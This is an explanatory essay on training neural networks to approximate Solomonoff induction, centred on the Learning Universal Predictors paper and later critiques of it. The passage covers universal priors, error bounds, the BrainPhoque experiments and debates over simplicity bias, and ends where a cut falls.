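# Learning Universal Predictors: training neural networks to approximate Solomonoff induction

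## Solomonoff induction and the recipe for training a network towards it

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a general method for predicting how a sequence will continue. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. As symbols arrive, it drops the programs whose output conflicts with them and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. In theory it can learn any pattern that a computer can generate, but no computer can carry it out exactly, so researchers have mostly used it as a standard for judging practical methods.

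In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether a neural network could learn from examples to approximate Solomonoff induction. They ran randomly chosen programs and trained networks to predict the outputs. They argued that, with enough data and a good enough network, this training leads to Solomonoff induction. Their argument combines a fact about random programs, which goes back to Solomonoff, with a fact about what networks learn when their training data come from many different sources.

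### Programs as explanations

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer. Its head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine as input and imitates it, so it can run any program. Work on prediction uses a variant called a monotone machine, which reads its program and writes its output from left to right without ever going back. Adding bits to the end of a program can therefore lengthen the output but never change what is already there.

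The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but a program for the random digits has to contain the digits. Switching to another reference machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, although the constant can be large.

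The universal prior turns these lengths into probabilities. Imagine feeding the machine coin flips in place of a program. Any particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves a program's weight. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the machine's output starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output starts with x

The sum counts each program only up to the bit at which x is complete, so the same program with extra bits appended is not counted again. A string gets a high M(x) if a short program prints it or, as Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, if many programs do. The probability that the next symbol is a, given x so far, is M(xa)/M(x). This is Bayesian updating in which every program starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ) and each new symbol removes the programs that did not print it.

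Suppose a predictor has seen 0101, and only two programs have outputs starting that way: a 5-bit program that continues with 0 and a 9-bit program that continues with 1. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%.

If a 1 arrives instead, the 5-bit program no longer fits the data and loses all its weight, because length matters only among programs that still fit. The 9-bit program then has all the weight and determines every later prediction. In the full method, infinitely many longer programs also fit 01011, so the 9-bit program would never have quite all the weight.

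### Solomonoff's bound

The toy case also shows why the method learns quickly. Log-loss, a standard score for predictors, is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose the 9-bit program is the true source. The universal prior gives the opening 0101 a probability of 1/32 + 1/512 = 17/512, so the log-loss on those four symbols is about 4.9 bits. The surprising 1 adds another 4.1 bits. The total is 9 bits, the length of the true program, and later symbols add nothing.

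The same reasoning works for any program. If a program of ℓ bits prints the sequence, that program alone contributes 2^(−ℓ) to M, so the total log-loss cannot exceed ℓ bits. Giving the right symbol a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit to the loss, so this can happen at most ℓ times. Grau-Moya and colleagues are referring to this bound when they promise fewer than N prediction errors on data from a program of N bits.

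Solomonoff's bound extends the result to sources that involve chance, such as a biased coin. Call the true source μ, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Grau-Moya and colleagues state the bound, in an early version of their paper, in terms of squared error:

Σ_t E[ Σ_a ( M(a | x_<t) − μ(a | x_<t) )² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

Here x_<t stands for the symbols before step t. The inner sum adds the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every possible symbol a. E averages this over the histories that μ might produce, and the outer sum runs over all steps. Since this infinite sum cannot exceed the fixed number on the right, the errors must shrink towards zero. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most about 693, so the expected squared error can exceed 0.01 on no more than about 69,300 steps, however long the sequence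 runs. The bound holds for any source whose probabilities can be computed by some program.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) credits the bound to Solomonoff's 1964 work, but Marcus Hutter, one of its co-authors, had dated it to 1978 in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (2001). For M as defined above, the bound holds only up to an additive constant, as Hutter notes in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007).

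More important for practice, the bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A short program can print a million 0s and then switch to 1s, and any predictor that has settled on 0s will be wrong at the switch. Hutter says that the bound gives no guarantee for the next prediction after a fixed number of observations. He also shows that after n 1s in a row, M gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)). That probability is higher when n is a simple number such as 2^20 than when n is a typical number of about the same size, because a short program can count to 2^20 and then stop.

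### Why no computer can run it

One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−ℓ) whenever a program of length ℓ finishes printing x. The running total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how much further it will rise, since a program that has printed nothing for a million steps might start printing on the next one. Predictions are harder to approximate because their estimates are ratios of two such totals, and a ratio can go up or down while both totals rise.

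Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give a short proof that no program can compute M. Suppose a program could compute M's predictions. Another program could then call it at every step and print a symbol to which M gives a probability of at most one half. The probability of the first t symbols under M would be at most 2^(−t), which tends to zero as t grows. But because a program prints the sequence, this probability must stay above a fixed positive number, which is a contradiction.

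The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used the same trick in 1963, and it applies to practical substitutes too. Neth explains that any prior a computer can evaluate, with probabilities that add up properly, gives probability zero to some sequence that a computer can generate. A computer can evaluate a trained network, so training cannot give the network Solomonoff's full guarantee. The realistic aim is to predict well on the sequences that programs commonly produce.

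### What a network learns from many sources

Grau-Moya and colleagues avoid the problem by not computing M. They use meta-training, which trains one network on sequences from many sources so that it learns to adapt to a new source from the sequence itself. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theory.

Each training step samples a new source θ with probability P(θ) and draws a sequence from it. The network predicts each symbol from the ones before it, and the training step adjusts the network's weights to lower the log-loss of these predictions. The network receives only the symbols, not the identity of the source.

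Averaged over all the sources, a training sequence τ turns up with probability P(τ) = Σ P(θ) P(τ | θ). This is the mixture of the sources. If the network gives τ a probability of π(τ), its expected log-loss is −Σ P(τ) log π(τ), and a standard result in information theory puts the minimum at π = P. So the best the network can do is to reproduce the mixture. Predicting the next symbol from the mixture then gives

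P(x_t | x_<t) = Σ P(θ | x_<t) P(x_t | θ, x_<t)

where P(θ | x_<t) is the probability of source θ in light of the symbols so far. A network that reaches the minimum therefore predicts as if it kept a list of all the sources and reweighted them after every symbol, even though nobody programmed it to do so. Its weights no longer change after training. All the adapting happens through the input sequence, which is what researchers call in-context learning.

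Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with coins of unknown bias. If all biases are equally likely, the Bayesian probability that the next toss is heads, after h heads in n tosses, is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so a predictor needs to track only the numbers of heads and tails. They trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory state from one symbol to the next, on sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory states, the pattern closely resembled the theoretical grid of counts, in which heads then tails leads to the same point as tails then heads.

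The theory also bounds regret, which is the extra log-loss a predictor incurs compared with one that knows the true source. The Bayesian mixture's total regret on a source θ is at most −log P(θ), so the bound is lower for sources that are more common in training. The trained network matches the mixture only if it can represent it, with enough memory to hold what matters about the past, and if training reaches the minimum loss. For sequences longer than those in training, the match also depends on how well the network generalises.

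### Random programs as the sources

Grau-Moya and colleagues use programs as the sources. If they sample each program p with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), the mixture is the universal prior by definition. Ortega and colleagues had already listed this case as an example of their theory, but Grau-Moya and colleagues were the first to train networks on such data, in 2024.

The idea works because M is easy to sample from, even though it can't be computed. To draw a sample, one flips coins, runs the resulting bits as a program and records the output. In the toy case above, about 16 out of every 17 training sequences that start with 0101 continue with a 0. A network that learns this frequency predicts correctly without finding either program.

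Three infinities still stand in the way. There are infinitely many programs, a program may run forever, and an output may never end. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore cap the program length at L bits, the running time at s steps and the output at n symbols. This gives what they call the computable Solomonoff prior:

M_{s,L,n}(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over programs p of at most L bits whose output within s steps starts with x

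The value is zero for any x longer than n symbols. Sampling from this prior takes finite time, and the prior approaches M as the three limits grow.

Propositions 4 and 6 in the paper show that samples are enough to estimate a prior's probabilities. When J outputs are sampled from M, the share that start with x converges to M(x) as J grows (Proposition 4). The same holds for the computable prior (Proposition 6). Both results follow from the law of large numbers, under which observed frequencies converge to the underlying probabilities.

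### Programs that stop printing

Some programs print x and then halt or loop forever without printing more. Their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards any continuation of x, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than one. An incomplete distribution like this is called a semimeasure.

If the toy case also includes another 5-bit program, which prints 0101 and stops, then out of 3,300 samples that start with 0101, about 1,600 continue with 0, 100 continue with 1, and 1,600 end. M gives a 0 a probability of 16/33 and a 1 a probability of 1/33. These don't sum to 1 because the other 16/33 belongs to the samples that end. The normalised universal prior divides each probability by their sum, which excludes those samples and gives 16/17 and 1/17, as before.

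Grau-Moya and colleagues chose to learn this normalised version because a network's output probabilities always add up to one. The original prior would need an extra "nothing more comes" symbol to absorb the missing probability. Training on that symbol would require distinguishing programs that have truly stopped from programs that merely ran out of time, because using it for the latter would teach the network something false. Sampling from the original prior is also less efficient. Leike and Hutter show that the normalised prior predicts just as well as M, though it is no easier to compute.

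In training, the change affects only the loss. Networks usually need sequences of a fixed length n, so *Learning Universal Predictors* pads shorter outputs with arbitrary symbols. It counts log-loss only up to the end of the program's real output, so the network learns nothing from the padding.

Proposition 8 shows that this is the right target. The estimated probability of a symbol after a given opening is the share of samples in which that symbol comes next, among those that have the opening and at least one further symbol. In the example, this is 1,600 out of 1,700. By the proposition, this share converges to the normalised computable prior as the number of samples grows, and lifting the three limits then leads to the normalised universal prior. The researchers rewrite the truncated loss as a sum with one term for each opening, and each term is smallest when the network's prediction equals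 this share. Each term is weighted by how often the opening occurs with a further symbol after it. Mistakes after a rare opening therefore add very little to the loss, even though such an opening may come from a perfectly good long program.

### Sampling some programs more often than others

Fair coin flips mostly produce dull programs, so it would help to sample promising ones more often. Theorem 9 allows this. Let Q be a different probability distribution over the bits of programs. The theorem states that the resulting prior is still universal if Q meets these conditions:

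- Q is computable, and it is a proper measure, meaning that the probabilities of the two ways to extend any program by one bit add up to the probability of the program.
- Every finite string of bits has a positive probability.
- Along any infinite string of bits, the probability of the first n bits tends to zero as n grows.

The positive probabilities ensure that every program can be sampled. The last condition ensures that the sampling never runs out of randomness, as it would if Q assigned a fixed positive probability to a single infinite string.

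The proof builds a new universal machine V, which uses arithmetic coding, a compression technique, to convert fair coin flips into a program distributed according to Q and then runs that program on the original machine. Sampling programs unevenly on the original machine is therefore equivalent to sampling them evenly on V. Grau-Moya and colleagues correctly describe uneven sampling as a way to gain efficiency without giving up universality, but changing the machine also changes which programs count as short, and therefore the constant in Solomonoff's bound.

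Q must be a proper measure, because otherwise the predictor may not converge to the correct probabilities. For example, if each program of length ℓ had weight 4^(−ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ), half the probability would be lost with every extra bit. On a sequence of fair coin tosses, a good predictor should converge to one half for each outcome, but with these weights the probability assigned to the symbol that actually occurs would fall below one third infinitely often.

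### What the argument takes for granted

Propositions 4, 6 and 8 show that samples from random programs contain the information needed to reconstruct the universal prior. To extend this result from data to networks, Grau-Moya and colleagues assume that the network can represent the target and that the training algorithm can find that representation. They call these assumptions "unrealistic" and say that the conclusion follows from them "tautologically".

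A program may need up to s steps to produce its output, and the researchers note that a straightforward approximation would need a network about s layers deep and wide enough to represent many programs in parallel. The network could be shallower if programs share parts of their computation. A network with a fixed input length n can match the prior only up to that length, so the input length would have to grow during training to reach the full prior.

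The paper notes in a footnote that an approximation's error at each step is added to Solomonoff's bound. The total stays finite if the network's error shrinks quickly enough along the sequence, but even a small constant error at every step makes it grow without limit, so the bound no longer guarantees a finite total error.

The argument requires separate assumptions about capacity and training. In theory, neural networks can carry out any computation, but the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, may never find the weights for the right one. The argument also requires unlimited data. There are 2^256 binary sequences of 256 symbols, so any real training set leaves out almost all of them, and the network has no frequencies to learn for an opening that never occurred in training. Its predictions there depend on how it generalises. Grau-Moya and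 colleagues leave the theory of generalisation aside and turn to experiments.

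## What the networks learned and how close that is to Solomonoff induction

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five kinds of network. The first four are recurrent networks, which include a plain version, the LSTM (designed to hold information for longer), and two versions with external memory, one using a stack and the other a tape. The fifth is the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, which can look back directly at every earlier symbol. The researchers trained each kind in three sizes, and each size three times from different random starting weights. Each run took 500,000 steps, with 128 sequences of up to 256 symbols per step, or 64 million sequences in total.

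The networks were small, ranging from 898 parameters for the smallest recurrent network to 4.7 million for the large Transformer, which had about ten times as many as the large LSTM. These counts are in the version of the paper published at ICML, a machine learning conference, but not in the preprint.

### Programs in BrainPhoque

For the program data, the researchers created BrainPhoque, a variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. A program works on a tape of 200 cells, each holding a number from 0 to 16. The language's seven instructions move a pointer left or right, add or subtract 1 in the current cell, print the cell's number, and open or close a loop. The program `+[.]`, for example, adds 1 to the first cell and then prints 1s forever.

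The sampler picks each new instruction at random, with probability 1/7, only when the running program needs it, so it spends no time on code that never runs. It stops after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols. Each instruction takes log₂ 7 (about 2.8) bits to specify, so a program of k instructions has a weight of 7^(−k).

The universal prior covers sources that involve chance because a program on a full universal machine can keep reading random bits while it runs. The researchers gave BrainPhoque's instruction for reading such bits a probability of zero, so the data cover only deterministic sequences, as the ICML version notes.

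Most random programs also produce uninteresting output. Only about 0.02% passed the researchers' filter, which required a full 256 symbols of output, not too much repetition and a program of at most 100 instructions. At that rate, the 64 million training sequences would include about 13,000 interesting ones. The researchers then learned which instructions tend to follow which in the interesting programs. Sampling new programs according to those patterns raised the share to 2.5%. They did not have time to retrain the networks on these programs, so all the results below come from uniform sampling.

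### Results on the three kinds of data

For comparison, the researchers trained separate networks on two other kinds of data. One consists of binary sequences from variable-order Markov sources, in which the probability of the next symbol depends on a varying number of recent symbols. For example, after a 0, the next symbol might be a 1 with probability 90% whatever came earlier, while after a 1, the probability might depend on the symbol before that. Each source can be described by a tree of these cases. An algorithm called Context Tree Weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture over all trees up to a given depth (24 in this experiment), so the best possible predictions are known.

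On 6,000 test sequences, the large Transformer and the large LSTM matched this optimum. In the example plotted in the paper, the Transformer's predictions are almost indistinguishable from the algorithm's. Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that the Transformer seems to compute a Bayesian mixture over trees, much as Solomonoff induction does over programs.

This is the researchers' strongest evidence, because it is the only one of the three tests with a known optimum. But the sources are mostly simple. Each branch of a tree splits with probability one half, so half of the trees never split and just describe a biased coin. About 70% look back at most two symbols. According to the ICML version, the researchers also chose the size of the large networks by enlarging the LSTM and the Transformer until they fitted this kind of data well. A good match here was therefore partly a result of that tuning,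 which the researchers did not do on program data.

The other comparison used 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting. Each network had to learn all 15 at once and infer the task from the sequence. Larger networks did better, and the large Transformer did best by a clear margin. Computer scientists rank such tasks in four levels by the kind of memory they require, and these 15 cover the lower three. *Learning Universal Predictors* notes that any reasonable approximation to Solomonoff induction would belong at the top level, which requires unlimited memory.

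On program data, larger networks again had lower regret. Because the sources are deterministic, a predictor that knows the program has no log-loss, so a network's regret equals its total log-loss. All the networks predicted more than 90% of the symbols correctly. This is easier than it sounds, because nearly all the outputs are regular and a network can do well by continuing a repeating pattern.

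The researchers also tested whether networks trained on program data could predict the other two kinds of data without further training. The Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks, though the paper calls the gain in accuracy small. The LSTMs transferred best to the Markov sources, after retraining on programs with a binary alphabet. In both cases the baseline gave every symbol the same probability, so a network could beat it just by learning that some symbols are more common than others. The results show that something useful carried over, but they don't show that it was a general ability to infer programs.

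All the networks got worse on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. The Transformers did worst, whatever their size. Their regret rose steeply after symbol 256 and was often ten times that of the other networks, while the LSTMs did best. The ICML version attributes the Transformers' failure mainly to the signals that mark each symbol's position, which take unfamiliar values beyond the training length. The theory guaranteed a match only up to the training length, but Solomonoff's bound covers sequences of any length, and these Transformers have no comparable guarantee.

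### The "Solomonoff upper bound"

All the networks also beat what the paper calls the Solomonoff upper bound, but this does not show that they predict at least as well as Solomonoff induction.

On an output x, the ideal predictor's log-loss is −log₂ M(x), where M is the universal prior. Since nobody can compute M(x), the researchers kept a single term of its sum. They took the program that had actually produced x, removed redundant parts such as a plus followed by a minus, and counted the remaining instructions:

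loss of the ideal predictor on x ≤ 2.8 bits × length of the shortened program

The ideal predictor's loss is below this number because the shortened program may not be the shortest one that prints x, and many other programs may print x too. The networks' actual target is the normalised prior, whose loss is lower still or equal because it gives at least as much probability to each observed symbol. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the bound loose.

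Suppose the shortened program has 20 instructions, so the bound is about 56 bits, and a network's loss is 30 bits. The network beats the bound whether the ideal predictor's loss is 29 bits or 8 bits, but it is nearly perfect in the first case and far off in the second. The researchers point out that beating the bound is not trivial, because the bound is calculated using the program, which the network never receives. This is a fair reason to think the networks learned something about which outputs are common. Measuring how close a network is to the ideal would require the gap between its average log-loss and the lowest average that any predictor could reach on the same data. The paper does not estimate this gap for program data.

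Learning Universal Predictors draws a suitably limited conclusion: "we cannot guarantee that our neural networks mimic [Solomonoff induction's] universality". It claims only that good approximations are possible in principle and that its experiments make practical progress towards them.

### Language models and the problem of evidence

The paper also suggests that in-context learning in large language models could be seen as a sign of rough Solomonoff induction. Several of its authors, including Genewein and Grau-Moya, returned to this idea in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026). They and their colleagues argue that a network trained to predict the next symbol of large and varied data implicitly learns to compress the data and to approximate Bayesian inference over the processes that produced them. They present this as a theoretical basis for understanding what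 language models can do.

If that is right, a language model should be able to predict the outputs of random programs. An informal experiment in 2025 tested this on GPT-2, a family of older language models trained on web text. On 10,000 binary sequences from random programs, a Transformer trained on such data had the lowest log-loss, but the GPT-2 models came close. All of them easily beat simple Markov models. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better, although they seemed slightly better on long sequences. The Transformer trained on program data had only 52,000 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, so the comparison may understate the benefit of that data.

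This result may occur because training on text also pushes a network towards Solomonoff induction, or because typical program outputs are so regular that any good pattern-finder can predict them. Average log-loss cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) generalise this problem into an objection in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. A network trained on human text minimises log-loss by reproducing what people write, and log-loss itself gives no extra weight to shorter programs. Good prediction is therefore "compatible with, but not diagnostic of" Solomonoff-like induction.

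The objection has less force against program data, as Zenil and colleagues partly concede. They accept that a network could in principle learn a limited form of Solomonoff induction, and they say that in the experiments of Grau-Moya and colleagues, the process that generates the programs supplies the structure that the log-loss lacks. Since the recipe is designed to put the weighting into the data, the dispute is mostly about what deserves the credit. It is still unclear whether the trained networks came close to that weighting. Zenil and colleagues suggest a more telling test, comparing sequences that look equally regular to an ordinary compression program but need programs of different complexity to generate them.

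Their own small experiment does not settle the matter. They gave several predictors the first 16 bits of a sequence and asked for the next 64. A Transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54% right, against 65% for a method that searched a list of 11,250 possible rules and gave more weight to rules with shorter descriptions. But this Transformer had no earlier training on other sequences, which is central to meta-training. A method that weighted all the matching rules equally got 75%, so the advantage over the Transformer came from having the right list rather than from favouring short descriptions.

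In a second test, Zenil and colleagues checked whether language models satisfy the regret bound that holds for every Bayesian mixture. A mixture that gives a predictor a weight of 0.10 can trail it by at most 3.32 bits (log₂ 10). They compared 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, against a simple method that predicts from symbol counts. After 24 symbols, the best model trailed the simple method by 4.5 bits and the median model trailed it by 36.5.

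Over 256 symbols, the three models closest to the limit levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind. A mixture that gave the counting method a weight between 2^(−7) and 2^(−13) would do the same, so these three could still be behaving like mixtures. Other models kept falling further behind, which is evidence against their behaving like mixtures. All 26 are general language models, however, so the test gives no direct evidence about networks trained on program data.

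### How much a small average gap can hide

A network can thus do well on average and still lack the guarantees of the predictor it is supposed to approximate. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how far the two can come apart. Let η be the gap described above, the number of bits by which a network's average log-loss on a whole sequence exceeds the lowest possible average. Let w be the weight of one particular source in the training mixture. Li and Teng prove that the network's total expected squared error on that source, which is the quantity in Solomonoff's bound, is at most

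1.1 × ( log₂(1/w) + η/w )

where 1.1 is a rounded constant. The first term resembles the guarantee for the exact mixture. The second is the price of approximation, and it grows very quickly as sources become rarer.

If a source has a weight of 2^(−20), or about one in a million, the exact mixture's total error on it is at most about 14. For a network with a gap of only 0.01 bits, η/w is about 10,486 and the bound is about 11,500. But the squared error at one step can't exceed 2, so the total over 256 symbols is already limited to 512, and the bound doesn't limit it any further.

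In BrainPhoque, sources become this rare very quickly. If only one program prints a given output and that program has six instructions, the output's weight is 7^(−6), or 1 in 117,649. With the same gap of 0.01 bits, the bound is about 1,300, which is already too large to be informative. Outputs that many programs print have more weight, so their bounds are smaller.

However, Li and Teng show that if one draws sources with the same weights as in training, the network's average squared error exceeds that of the exact mixture by at most η ln 2, which is less than 0.007 in the example. The two results are compatible because a source with a weight of one in a million contributes only a millionth of its error to the average.

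To show that the worst case is real, Li and Teng construct a predictor that suffers it:

1. Choose a source that always prints the same sequence, and an opening of that sequence to which the exact mixture gives a very small probability q.
2. Copy the exact mixture everywhere except along this sequence after the opening. There, for the next N symbols, predict 0 and 1 with equal probability.
3. Each changed prediction adds at most 1 bit of log-loss when it comes into play, which happens with a probability of at most q. The average log-loss therefore rises by at most qN bits.
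4. On the chosen source, every changed prediction comes into play and adds one half to the squared error, for a total of N/2.

With q = 2^(−20), the predictor could guess blindly for 236 symbols after a 20-symbol opening, and its average log-loss would rise by less than 0.0003 bits. That fault is too small to notice in a training run that stops within 0.01 bits of the optimum. If N is as large as the gap allows, the error is about η/(2q). Li and Teng prove that, for the universal mixture, infinitely many sources have openings rare enough for this error to match the upper bound up to a constant factor.

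The construction shows only what a small average gap permits, and training may not produce such a network. A real network uses the same weights for all its predictions, so it may not easily fail on one rare sequence while predicting similar ones well. It may also fail on many rare sequences together. The theorems don't settle this, because the only property of the network they use is the size of its gap.

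They also depend on the error measure. The average-case result holds for squared error and log-loss, but Li and Teng give a counterexample for squared Hellinger error, which compares the square roots of probabilities. The ICML version of *Learning Universal Predictors* states Solomonoff's bound in terms of squared Hellinger error.

Li and Teng extend the average-case result to networks trained on a finite number of sequences. The extra error from limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of sequences grows, but in their proof the rate depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. For program data that probability is tiny, so the result guarantees little in practice. The result also assumes that test sequences are no longer than training sequences. The Transformers failed on longer sequences, which Li and Teng list as an open problem.

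Their last main theorem covers tests that draw on sources in different proportions from the training data. The extra error on a family of tasks depends on the family's total weight W in training, and is of order log(1/W) + η/W. This is one explanation for the small transfer to the algorithmic tasks. Programs that print sorted lists or correct sums are probably very rare among random BrainPhoque programs, so the average loss on program data can be low even if the loss on these programs is high.

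The same theorem suggests that adding such tasks to the training data would help. If they make up 10% of the mixture and the gap is again 0.01 bits, the network's average squared error on them is at most about 3.2 more than that of an ideal predictor built for those tasks alone, however rarely random programs would produce them.

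## Where the preference for simple explanations comes from

A trained network may favour simple patterns because short programs produced much of its training data. It may also do so because networks of its kind tend to learn simple functions whatever the data. What counts as simple depends on the reference machine, which determines how long a program must be to produce a given pattern.

In Grau-Moya and colleagues' theory, the preference for simple explanations comes from the data alone. With unlimited data and a network that can represent anything, every network that reaches the lowest loss makes the same predictions, so the network's own bias toward simplicity makes no difference. They accept that this bias matters when data are limited.

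The paper's experiments used limited data. BrainPhoque outputs use 17 symbols, so there are about 410 million possible openings of seven symbols, far more than the 64 million training sequences. Most of these openings never appeared in training, so a network's predictions after them had to depend on its own tendencies.

The theory works with any universal reference machine, but *Learning Universal Predictors* acknowledges that the machines it uses do not necessarily give high probability to tasks that people care about. Those tasks are common in books and code because people wrote both.

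### Networks with random weights

The paper cites research suggesting that networks are biased towards simple functions before any training. In 2018, Dingle, Camargo and Louis argued that many processes for turning inputs into outputs are strongly biased towards simple outputs. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis applied the idea to deep learning the same year, arguing that networks generalise well because most settings of their weights produce simple functions.

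Mingard and colleagues followed with *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (preprint 2023, journal version 2025). As Sterkenburg (2026) describes in *Solomonoff Induction*, they drew the weights of a small network at random and looked at which Boolean function, or table of yes-or-no answers, it computed. The probability of a function f was roughly 2^(−K̃(f)), where K̃ estimates complexity by how well a standard compression method shortens the table. Different ways of drawing the weights gave much the same result.

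With seven yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^128 such functions. If all were equally likely, a random draw would almost never produce the one that always answers yes. Under the rule above, a function with an estimated complexity of 10 bits comes up about once in a thousand draws. The rule has the same form as the universal prior, with random weights in place of random programs.

Some AI safety researchers go further and argue informally that deep learning is a low-compute approximation of Solomonoff induction. Their argument starts with programs that are all 100 bits long and equally likely. If a program needs only its first 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs do the same thing. For a program that needs 60 bits, only 2^40 do. The simpler one is therefore 2^40 times as likely, just as under the universal prior. In a neural network, the weights correspond to the program. A simple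 function leaves many weights free to vary, so it takes up more of the space of possible weights, and training is more likely to find it.

One reply comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies these volumes. Near a given solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The learning coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights must be set. Halving ε divides the volume by about 2^5 (5 bits) for a solution with λ = 5 and by about 2^10 (10 bits) for one with λ = 10.

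This kind of simplicity differs from description length. A network with a fixed number of layers can't run a loop a million times, as a short program can, so it may need a great many precisely set weights to compute the same function.

Critics of the informal argument also point out that training moves in small steps from a starting point rather than picking weights at random from those that fit. Some simple functions are very hard to reach in small steps. Suppose each example has 50 inputs, and its label records whether an odd number of the inputs in a secret subset are on. Naming the subset takes only 50 bits, and simple algebra can usually recover it from slightly more than 50 examples. But a guess at the subset that is wrong about even one input predicts the labels no better than chance, so training has almost no guidance about which step to take.

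The argument's proponent accepts that it is simplified and that what training can find also matters. The experiments with random weights remain good evidence that networks have a simplicity bias. They don't show that this bias matches the universal prior, because the compression method is only a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and the experiments use untrained networks.

### Simple on which machine?

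If an interpreter for machine V takes c bits on machine U, any program for V can run on U with those c bits in front, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) + c. An interpreter for U on V gives the same kind of bound in the other direction. The larger of the two interpreter lengths is called the invariance constant, and defenders of Solomonoff induction often cite it to show that the choice of machine hardly matters.

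Sterkenburg replies that this depends on fixing the two machines first, in which case the constant becomes negligible per symbol as the sequence grows. If one fixes the sequence first, one can find two machines that assign it complexities differing by any amount.

Even a small constant can reverse a prediction. In the toy case with a 5-bit and a 9-bit program, the next symbol was 0 with a probability of about 94%. On a machine that swaps the two lengths, the next symbol is 1 with the same probability.

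For exact Solomonoff induction, the wrong machine adds at most about c bits of log-loss in total. An approximation can suffer far more. Li and Teng consider a network trained on the universal prior of one machine and tested on sources weighted by the prior of another. Its average squared error exceeds that of the ideal predictor for the second machine by an amount of order

c + 4^c η

at most, where η is again the network's gap from the lowest possible average log-loss. One factor of 2^c arises because a source's shortest program may be c bits shorter on the second machine. The other arises because the weights on each machine have to add up to one.

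With a gap of 0.01 bits, Li and Teng's full formula limits the excess to about 4 when c is 2. When c is 10, the limit is about 7,900, which is useless because the maximum for 256 symbols is 512. Interpreters usually take hundreds of bits, and Li and Teng acknowledge that the constants may be large.

Neth builds a dilemma out of the choice of machine and the fact that no computer can run Solomonoff induction. Defenders have an answer to each problem:

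- The choice of machine does not matter in the long run, because two Solomonoff predictors with different machines both converge to the true probabilities on data from any computable source, and therefore to each other.
- The lack of an exact algorithm does not matter, because one can use a computable approximation.

The answers can't be combined, because a computable approximation fails to converge on some computable sources. Two approximations therefore need not converge to each other.

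A defender can make the weaker claim that two Bayesian mixtures still converge to each other on any source that both include, even if each leaves out many others. By Li and Teng's result, an imperfect network also keeps some guarantee when the machine changes. This reply is reasonable for machines that are close to each other, but the defender then has to explain why those are the right machines.

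Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity contributes to the success of even exact Solomonoff induction. The method eventually succeeds on every computable source because it gives each one some positive weight. In 2017 he proved a result, similar to Theorem 9 in *Learning Universal Predictors*, that drawing programs from other distributions gives the same class of predictors, even when length alone no longer determines a program's probability. Being free to choose the distribution helps researchers sample programs efficiently, but it also weakens the claim that short programs should get more weight.

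However, a positive weight guarantees only that the predictor eventually succeeds. The bound on its total error on a source grows with log(1/w), where w is the source's weight, so the weights affect how fast it learns each source. Since the weights add up to at most one, fewer than 1,000 sources can have a weight above 1/1,000. Any universal predictor therefore has to favour a few sources over infinitely many others, but universality does not determine which ones.

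Sterkenburg also argues that calling a real predictor an approximation of Solomonoff induction is uninformative. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can design a universal machine that, within certain limits on program length and running time, imitates only that predictor, so every learning method counts as an approximation. The advice to move closer to the ideal then amounts to considering as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether all the mathematics was needed to reach that advice.

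This criticism is weaker against Grau-Moya and colleagues, who chose a small and fairly ordinary language rather than designing one around a particular predictor. Their networks therefore have a definite target, and in principle one could measure how far they fall short of it. But Sterkenburg is right that universality gives no reason to prefer BrainPhoque to other languages. He makes a similar point about Mingard and colleagues. If networks favour functions that are simple according to a certain compression method, researchers still have to work out which kinds of data this bias suits.

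### Which programs make good training data

Changing the distribution that programs are sampled from changes what counts as simple, as with the sampler that Grau-Moya and colleagues learned from interesting programs. It chooses each instruction based on the previous two. On average, the probability of the print instruction rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while that of each loop bracket fell to 0.07. A print instruction therefore adds about 0.9 fewer bits to a program's length than before, and each bracket adds about 1 bit more. Pairs of instructions that cancel each other out almost disappeared.

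These changes made interesting outputs over 100 times as common. Two later projects tested how the choice of programs affects what a network learns.

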